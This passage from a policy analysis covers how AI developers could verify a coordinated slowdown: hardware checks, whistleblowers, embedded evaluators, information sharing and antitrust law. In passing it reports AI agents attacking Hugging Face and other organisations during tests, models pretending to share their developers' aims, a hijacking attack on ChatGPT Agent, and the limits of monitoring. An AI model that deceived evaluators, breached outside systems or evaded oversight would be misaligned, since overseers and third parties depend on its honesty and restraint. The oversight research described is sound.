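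Separate devices avoid part of this problem because the two sides can design them for security and add them to existing chips. One proposal puts a secure processor next to an AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought this might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides trust. The verifier would still need other tests to interpret the recordings, and they would not help it find hidden clusters.

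Cryptographic proofs could in theory reveal even less. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without disclosing anything else, and the statement could be that a model came from approved training code. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include cryptographic proof of training, while seven include on-site inspectors. A certificate signed by a chip offers weaker assurance than a mathematical proof because it is only as reliable as the chip. Even a perfect proof covers only the work that a developer chooses to prove, so the verifier would still have to establish what the chips did the rest of the time.

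### What employees know

A large training project involves many people, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A whistleblower programme could let some employees see part of what their employer had declared, arrange regular meetings between them and the verifier, and pay for accurate reports. To protect trade secrets, the verifier could ask only questions from an agreed list.

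Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, since other industries and treaties already use them. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because a violator would involve as few people as possible and choose loyal ones. If 50 people know about a violation and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If only five people know, it is less than 10%. As AI systems take over more of AI development, fewer people may know about any given project.

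Employees can also strengthen the technical checks, because tampering with a sensor or altering a chip's design would probably require help from several people, any of whom could report it.

### What an alarm proves

No check is perfect, so the verifier has to decide how much to believe a result. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is breaking their agreement. A check catches 90% of violations but also raises a false alarm for 5% of those who comply. Among 1,000 such rivals, 100 would be violating the agreement, and 90 of them would set off the alarm. Of the 900 that complied, 45 would set it off too. The alarm would therefore be right in 90 of 135 cases, or about 67%. A clean result would be wrong in 10 of 865 cases, or about 1.2%.

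A third of these alarms are false, so an alarm justifies little more than a closer look. A second, independent check of the same quality would raise the probability of a violation from 67% to 97% if it also gave an alarm, and lower it to 17% if it did not. If two honest developers each undergo one such check every month, there is a 71% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. One false alarm would be enough to end an agreement like the one in Fudenberg and Koh's slowdown model. Coe and Vaynman's model does not have this problem because they assume that monitoring can miss cheating but never gives a false alarm.

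Baker and colleagues suggest responding to doubts in steps. The verifier could first ask for an explanation, then investigate a particular site, then demand closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown of some clusters, and impose partial penalties only if doubts remained. Each step takes time, so the whole process has to fit within the longest detection lag the developers can tolerate.

A clean result can reassure even a suspicious developer. If the developer had initially put the chance of a violation at 50%, a clean result would reduce it to 9.5%. The developer would then be about 90% sure that its rival was complying, well above the 2/3 it needs in the assurance game.

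Refusing a check is also uncertain evidence of a violation. Nuclear inspectors may treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, but Iraq obstructed inspections after it had suspended its banned programmes. Suppose that 90% of violators refuse a very intrusive inspection, and that 30% of honest developers also refuse, to protect their secrets. If the initial chance of a violation is 10%, a refusal raises it only to 25%. If a less intrusive inspection reduced refusals among honest developers to 3%, and violators still refused as often, a refusal would raise the chance to 77%. Protecting secrets therefore makes refusals more informative and agreements easier to accept.

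### How checks combine

Several weak checks can combine into a strong one. If three independent checks each miss half of all violations, only 12.5% of violations (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) get past all three.

That figure assumes that the checks fail independently. Suppose instead that they share a weakness, such as reliance on the same incomplete list of data centres, and that 20% of violations escape all three for this reason. If each check still misses half of all violations, it misses 37.5% of the rest. Together the three then miss 20% plus 0.8 × 0.375³, or about 24% of violations, almost twice as many as independent checks would miss.

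This is why Baker and colleagues combine layers that depend on different things. An employee could still report a violation if a chip were flawed, and power meters would still give the same readings if employees kept quiet out of loyalty. Some dependence between layers is hard to avoid, however. Licences that lock chips, for instance, work only if someone has first found the factories and older clusters, which depends mainly on inspectors, intelligence and satellite images.

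More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of the three checks wrongly flags 5% of honest developers, about 14% of honest developers will be flagged at least once. If the verifier acts only when at least two checks flag a developer, false accusations fall to about 0.7%, but the verifier catches only half of all violations instead of 87.5%. A sensible compromise is to open a confidential inquiry after one alarm and require more evidence before telling the other developers that someone has broken the agreement.

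### What remains hard to verify

Research on new algorithms leaves few physical traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could verify limits on such research. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and few people can advance the frontier, so a verifier could in principle monitor large experiments and known experts' work. Monitoring the experts will reveal less if AI systems take over more of the research. A better algorithm also reduces the computing power needed for a forbidden model, which weakens every check that detects only large-scale work.

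A growing supply of chips causes a similar problem during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival powers and finds that a secret project catches up with the frozen frontier sooner as computing power increases, leaving the other side less time to respond. Monitoring that is adequate at the start of a pause may therefore be inadequate two years later.

Verifiers would also struggle to check how a developer uses its internal models. Power readings may distinguish training a model from running one, but they cannot show what a running model is being used for. To check Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, a verifier would have to know what Anthropic asked the model to do and judge whether the work counted as exempt safety research. It would also have to account for every copy of the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model in one well-guarded, closely monitored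 data centre, which would be easier for a new internal model than for one that serves millions of customers.

The rules themselves may also fail to prevent what the developers want to prevent. A model could still be dangerous even if a verifier confirmed that it used less computing power than the rules permit. Baker and colleagues treat writing good rules as a separate problem from checking whether developers follow them.

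None of these methods can verify intentions, because an exploiter that complies only because it expects to be caught has the same clean record as a sincere developer. Coe and Vaynman argue that this doesn't matter if monitoring is good enough, because a party that is sure cheating would be caught will comply regardless of its intentions. Their argument works for activities that a verifier can see, but for algorithmic research and the use of internal models, developers will still have to rely partly on their beliefs about one another's intentions.

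### Methods that companies could use

AI developers cannot check on each other in all the ways that states can. They have no right to enter a rival's data centre, and spying on a competitor would expose them to prosecution or a lawsuit. But a check that would fail against a state might be good enough between companies. Scher and Thiergart assume a violator with a government's resources, which might spend billions of dollars on evading the checks. A company, by contrast, usually buys its chips and electricity from other businesses, cannot stop its employees from leaving, and has to answer to courts and auditors.

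Many developers rent computing power from the same few cloud providers and buy chips from the same manufacturers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a comparison between cloud providers and banks, which governments use to monitor the flow of money. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long. With the customer's permission, it could report the total to an auditor without revealing any code. In one of the earlier examples, an impatient developer could tolerate a detection lag of about four months, and a monthly report would be well within that limit.

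The comparison with banks does not hold when a developer owns its computers, as xAI does in Memphis. Google is even harder to check this way because it designs AI chips, runs its own cloud and develops models. If it reported on its own computing power, its rivals would have to trust the figures. But outside factories make Google's chips, so their production records could provide an independent count. Google would have to agree to the records' release, because manufacturers normally keep customers' orders confidential.

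Contracts could replace some state powers. Developers could all agree to let the same auditor see records from their suppliers, visit their data centres and speak to a sample of employees, and to pay a large penalty if they lied or refused. They would probably want an auditor from outside the industry, since a rival's staff would learn too much. The inspectors who enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention are a partial precedent. They visit private chemical plants as well as military sites, but they do so under a treaty.

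Narrow claims are easier to check than broad ones. For example, an auditor could check Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay without inspecting the model or judging its safety. It could get a list of the clusters large enough for the pretraining run, compare the list with records from Anthropic's cloud providers, and check that other work took up nearly all of the clusters' time from November to January. It might also rerun a small sample of that work and interview some of the engineers who would have run the training.

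If the figures matched, rivals would have good evidence that no large pretraining run took place during those weeks, but they would still not know when Anthropic had originally meant to start. An auditor could settle that in future if developers deposited fingerprints of their training schedules in advance and later showed the schedules only to the auditor.

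## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An evaluator who works inside a developer can read its private records and tell rivals only whether the developer is following a particular rule. For example, an evaluator checking Anthropic's delayed pretraining might report only that no large run took place before January. Rivals would learn nothing about the model's design or the data. Such a narrow finding comes close to the ideal inspection in Coe and Vaynman's model, which reveals only whether the other side is arming.

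In one version of *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a single auditor tests several developers' models for dangerous capabilities, and all the developers pause if any model fails. They resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds. The auditor would not have to say which model had failed or how capable it was. Using one auditor also makes a pass mean the same thing at each developer, but a leak from that auditor would do more damage than a leak from one who knew only one developer's secrets.

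Anthropic has published a list of what an evaluator needs, which according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) consists of expertise, independence, access that includes training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. Expertise includes knowing how a test can go wrong, such as when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Independence means holding no shares in the developer and not depending on it for money or operations.

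Rivals also have to believe the finding for it to help them coordinate. In the previous section's example, a clean result raised a suspicious rival's confidence from 50% to about 90%. If the rival suspects that the evaluator would keep quiet about half of its alarms, the same result raises its confidence to only 64%, just below the 2/3 it needs in the assurance game. This is true even if the evaluator would in fact report every alarm.

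A short finding is harder to believe because readers cannot retrace the reasoning. An evaluator can at least say which conclusions rest on secret evidence, as METR tried to do in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had relied on internal tests, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey about how the company used its own models, but Anthropic published only summaries of these. METR saw some of the underlying evidence but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

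### The promises of September 2026

In the September essay that called for a slower pace, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that Anthropic followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Outlook India reported that Altman said OpenAI would adopt the approach too.

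Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke days later of "editorial independence". But two anonymous sources quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) said that in private negotiations, as late as 5 October, both developers wanted strict control over what evaluators published because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

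The developers also feared that evaluators would carry secrets to a rival. One remedy under discussion was to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would still let one organisation send separate teams to both. Another was to have the developer's employees watch the evaluators at work, which would make it hard for staff to speak to the evaluators in confidence.

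### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026). A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

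On 15 October Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR that comes much closer to Amodei's promise. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic reported that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share it when an assessment depends on it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team learns.

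METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that it defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

These terms would suit a finding about pace. METR's team could check the pretraining delay in the way already described, and ask whether researchers respected the 14-day wait, without knowing the architecture. But Anthropic regards information about its computing power as commercially sensitive, so METR might have to publish its conclusion without the supporting figures.

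Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. Those in the lowest of its three tiers carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier when Anthropic announced the system.

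By 5 November, METR had published reviews of the sections on misalignment and automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. Its list of publications up to that date includes no general assessment of whether Anthropic follows its own safety commitments. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and proposed that federal law require them.

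### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It offered them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and copies of models saved during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026). The assignments differ a good deal, as Mowshowitz described in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026):

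- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would detect this.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for its results. A broader study of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement.
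- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with a longer study intended for early 2027.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although outsiders know least about those models.

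Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell well short of Altman's promise. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The projects may well uncover faults in particular models, but a rival could not learn from them whether OpenAI was keeping to a slowdown.

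Some weeks earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to third parties. This matters because an evaluator with full access to the files still depends on employees to say which ones are important.

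### The White House Accord and other outside checks

OpenAI linked its four agreements to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026), each signatory promised to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the controls, have an outside auditor or evaluator check them too, and make an independent board committee responsible for correcting faults. The accord names no common auditor or method, but the companies are to meet regularly to set standards.

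The accord's auditor reports to a committee of the developer's own board, which could help directors who do not trust what managers tell them. Rivals learn the result only if someone publishes it. Even then, two developers could both pass audits of very different difficulty.

How much weight a pass deserves also depends on who chose the tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body, distinguishes assessors who check how a developer carried out its own assessment from those who apply independent methods. The first kind may confirm that a developer correctly ran a test that was too easy. The report lets developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them.

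Government institutes do not need a developer's money, but they have tested models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. The institute's staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the AI agent, the attack succeeded about half the time. This is good evidence that outsiders find faults that a developer has missed. But testing a product gives them little information about how fast its developer is training the next model.

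| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | What the evaluator checks | What rivals can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic and METR** | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | METR's findings, after narrow redactions |
| **OpenAI's four assessors** | OpenAI | Selected models, training and tests | Some published findings, after redactions |
| **White House Accord** | Each developer | Whether its controls and monitoring work | Nothing, unless someone publishes it |
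| **Government institutes** | Developer and institute agree | Mainly dangerous capabilities and security flaws | Results that they release |

State law could take some of these choices away from developers. SB 315, an Illinois bill that Anthropic backed, provides for mandatory audits, so a developer could not avoid examination by declining to invite evaluators. California's registry of auditors could make it easier to see who does this work. But neither measure by itself stops a developer from choosing a friendly auditor.

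Amodei had asked for something stronger in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026), he wanted qualified third parties to test models for dangers involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model, much as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. Such a law would make developers take unfavourable findings seriously, but it would also give them more reason to want a lenient evaluator.

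### Whether evaluators will be lenient

An evaluator that depends on a developer for fees or access may avoid findings that would lose it the next assignment. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

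The trial covered 473 factories over two years. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the factories' chimneys and drains, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

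Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limits. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditing firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that poor incentives, rather than a lack of skill, had caused the false reports.

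The factories then cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the usual spread in readings between factories, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction. Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the trial provides little evidence of how much random assignment, central payment or back-checking would achieve alone.

None of the AI arrangements assigns evaluators at random or has a central fund to pay them. Anthropic and OpenAI picked their own evaluators, and the accord lets every signatory do the same. METR comes nearest to the Gujarat system on payment, because it accepts no compensation for assessing risks and raises money elsewhere. In August 2026 it announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million in six months. Faculty and Goodfire are at the other extreme. Faculty's parent company does other business with Anthropic,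 and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Evaluators can be lenient even when developers don't pay them. METR said that its dependence on good working relationships with developers affected its early 2026 pilot assessment of four developers' internal agents. This influenced the pilot's design, which offered participants a "silent exit", as well as smaller decisions. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and in some cases refrained from making an unflattering claim. A central fund would therefore not remove the pressure to be lenient if developers could still decide whom to admit.

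Random assignment would deal with that pressure more directly, but few organisations have the skill to assess a frontier model. Developers could agree on a list of, say, five acceptable evaluators and have a third party choose one at random. A developer might be less willing to let an unfamiliar evaluator into its offices than one it had worked with for years. It would also have to give up the power to replace an evaluator whose reports it disliked.

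Back-checking, in which a second evaluator repeats a random sample of the first one's work, is probably the easiest feature to add. Apollo and METR will both look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's models, so one might happen to expose an error by the other, but nobody has arranged back-checks. The sample could be small. If a second evaluator re-examined one finding in five, an evaluator that had softened five findings would face a 67% chance that at least one would be reviewed.

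Repeating an assessment of an AI model is harder than measuring smoke again. Two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model meant to deceive its tester, but they should agree on how many chips were training a model in December. Back-checks by a second evaluator would therefore work best on the narrow factual claims that a slowdown depends on, provided the developer gave that evaluator the same access as the first.

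## What competitors may tell each other about safety

Warnings are faster than embedded evaluators, who take weeks to put in place and longer to report. A developer that discovers a way around its safeguards can warn its rivals the same day, and a deployer that sees a model misbehave can tell the developer immediately. These warnings require little trust, and American competition law rarely prohibits them. The law treats agreements between rivals to delay their products much more harshly, and a slowdown would require such an agreement.

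### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main standing channel between developers is the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

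- Flaws in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
- Threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models.
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting without human control.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine safety and security purposes for which members may use shared information. These include testing models, repairing weaknesses and training a model to close a known safety gap. If OpenAI learned through the Forum that a Google model was unusually good at breaking into computers, it could use that information to build a test for the same ability, but not to decide when to launch its own model.

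The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had exchanged all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. In May the Forum added that these exchanges had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it did not say which ones. The members fund the Forum, and outsiders cannot check the claim.

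Because the agreement is voluntary, a member can read the others' warnings and send none of its own. The Forum's published descriptions of the agreement mention no deadline for sharing. The agreement also leaves out xAI and every Chinese developer, although the Forum said in February that it intended to try sharing with other frontier companies.

The Forum wants to keep this channel separate from the reports on serious incidents that laws may require companies to send to governments. It argues that companies would share less if a warning to rivals automatically created a duty to report to a regulator. That is probably right, but the separation also means regulators may never hear about near misses that all six members know about.

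### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and both relaxed some safeguards for the tests. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with misuse. It also found that o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. This second finding is more believable because Anthropic had no commercial reason to publish it.

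Neither company let the other test an unreleased model. Nicholas Felstead, a legal researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that fear of regulators may have been the reason. Ordinary commercial secrecy would explain it equally well. Either way, the tests covered only products each company could already buy, so neither could learn from them about the models its rival was training.

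### How late the news arrives

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI only found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. OpenAI published that report on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. About 95% of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test were running an internal research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, so rivals could not have discovered the problem by testing OpenAI's products.

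For four days, the public knew about the attack while the developer behind it had not yet traced it to its own agents. If Hugging Face had sent technical traces of the attack to every large developer on 16 July, each could have searched its records for them. But Hugging Face does not belong to the Forum, and the agreement covers only members.

Anthropic's breaches took longer to come out. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The disclosure came ten days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack, which may mean that one developer's incident prompts others to check their own records.

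A three-month delay in detecting a breach would be tolerable for some of the slowdown agreements in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Three months is far too long to delay a warning about agents that may still be active, or a warning to a deployer running the same AI model.

A developer takes less legal risk in discussing safety with a deployer than with a rival developer, because a supplier and its customer normally have to discuss the product's faults. But a cloud business that also develops AI could pass information about a customer's unreleased model to its own model-building team, unless a contract restricts how it may use the information, as the Forum's agreement does.

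A safety programme can also raise legal questions by excluding some organisations. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to a powerful Mythos model to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel* cites an analysis in the journal ProMarket arguing that the project could break competition law because only members received the model. Opening the model to everyone would remove that objection, but it would also give attackers the same tool.

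### Why a joint delay is riskier than a shared test

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on the subject, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification. These "per se" offences include fixing prices, dividing up markets and restricting output.

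Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applied this distinction to AI developers. If two developers jointly design a better test for dangerous biological knowledge, each remains free to decide what to build, when to sell it and at what price. He thinks most work of this kind would survive a legal challenge. If they agree to hold back their next models for three months, they replace two independent decisions with a joint one, and a court might call that a restriction of output. Good intentions would not make a price agreement lawful either, for example if two developers promised never to sell their safest models below a certain price so that both could afford safety research.

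Some exchanges of information are also risky, even without an agreement. Rivals that know each other's release dates, prices or customers can compete less aggressively without promising to. This complicates a slowdown, because a rival's planned training and release dates are among the facts that would show whether it was slowing down.

Passing such facts through a third party may not remove the legal risk. In July 2026 an appeals court revived a lawsuit accusing Atlantic City casino hotels of fixing room rates through shared software (Legal 500, *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update*, 2026). The judges relied partly on the claim that each hotel knew its competitors were also supplying private data. Another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels in 2025. An AI evaluator that reported only whether a developer was following a safety rule would reveal much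 less than the software allegedly did. Still, the conflicting rulings make it hard to predict how a court would treat it.

A developer might still argue under the rule of reason that a pause protects the public, but Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that the Supreme Court has rejected a similar argument. An association of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI developers could reply that a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought their products and so could not protect themselves by choosing a safer supplier. Courts have also sometimes declined to condemn an unfamiliar arrangement outright. In a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court weighed the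 arrangement's benefits because sports teams cannot compete at all without agreeing on some rules.

Losing an antitrust suit would be expensive, since private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. Even a small legal risk can affect whether developers cooperate. In the assurance game at the start, mutual caution was worth 4 to each developer. Suppose that the risk of a lawsuit over a joint pause reduces this to 3.5 and changes nothing else. For caution to be the better choice, a developer must then be 80% sure that its rival will be careful, instead of 67%. If the risk reduces the value to 2.5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because racing against a careful rival is worth 3, and a developer does better by racing even if it trusts its rival to be careful.

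### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed proposal for a joint pause is *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the proposal, when one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, all the developers pause work on similar models and publish no related research while they investigate the danger and add safeguards. The previous section described the version with a shared auditor.

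Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead's assessment of the legal risk differs for each:

| Version | What holds the developers to the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| **Contract** | A contract among the developers | High, since a court may condemn it outright |
| **Shared auditor** | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | Lower, but one developer's failed test still stops another's work |
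| **Legal requirement** | A law or regulation | None |

The voluntary version is the one developers could adopt today with the least legal risk, but it also gives them the least reason to expect that their rivals will stop. A contract with deadlines, inspections and penalties would be more dependable, but Felstead notes that those features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

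A conditional commitment falls somewhere between the first two versions. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. One company's statement is not an agreement, but if several companies published matching statements and then all slowed down, a plaintiff could argue that they had made an agreement in public. OpenAI promises in its Charter to assist a rival that is close to AGI, and Felstead sees a related problem there because the rival would have to consent.

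### Amodei's waiver and Altman's reply

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace and wrote that it would help if the American government mediated talks between developers "or at least" enabled them. He said the government did not need to take part but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

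Lehane's and Amodei's positions conflict less than they appear to, because Lehane was talking about conversations on safety, which current law mostly allows, while Amodei also wanted developers to coordinate their speed. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This exemption would go much further than a waiver for certain conversations.

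Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the four companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They cite the executives' public replies to Amodei and the July letter from employees as evidence of coordination. The lawsuit may discourage executives from making such public statements, which help rivals establish common knowledge.

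The plaintiffs face at least two difficulties. They have to show an agreement, and courts do not infer one merely from rivals behaving alike. Hassabis's qualified endorsement of Amodei's proposal falls well short of a settled plan. They also have to show that they were harmed. In a separate case against Google, a judge dismissed consumers' claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would have existed without the company's conduct. AI subscribers would similarly need evidence that better models would have reached them sooner.

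### Ways to reduce the legal risk

The quickest remedy would be guidance from the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal agencies that enforce competition law. They issued similar guidance in 2014, when they announced that companies could normally share technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signs of an attack. That reasoning extends easily to jailbreaks and incident reports, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that it does not settle questions about release dates or the pace of development.

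The agencies also had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The guidelines included "safety zones" for some collaborations, such as those where the partners together held no more than 20% of a market, or where at least three independent research efforts could replace theirs. The leading AI developers would probably not have qualified. The agencies began consulting on replacement guidelines on 23 February 2026, according to the Mercatus Center. In June, Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, asked Congress for clear guidance on what security information companies may share (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

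Since September the agencies have talked about AI safety but do not appear to have issued anything. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, said that existing law could accommodate safety cooperation and offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. Bloomberg reported that his department was considering guidance. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether developers needed such guidance.

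Developers can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter instead of waiting for general guidance. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even the first answer states only its present intention, and neither it nor any general guidance would stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing. Felstead suggests that the risk of getting the third answer deters developers from asking, because it would leave them as uncertain as before and might attract an investigation.

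Congress could offer more protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures. Ventures that notify the agencies can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Joint work on tests would probably qualify, but the Act excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and remain open to review.

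Another precedent is a 2015 law that exempts exchanges of information about cyber threats from antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for dangers from frontier models and proposed letting the agencies ask a court to stop any abuse. The draft covers exchanging "information or assistance", so a promise to stop training would probably fall outside it. Felstead also mentions the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a legal defence when they carry out voluntary agreements that the President has arranged for national defence.

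If Congress instead required developers to pause when a model crossed a certain threshold, the developers would not need an exemption, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### The European Union

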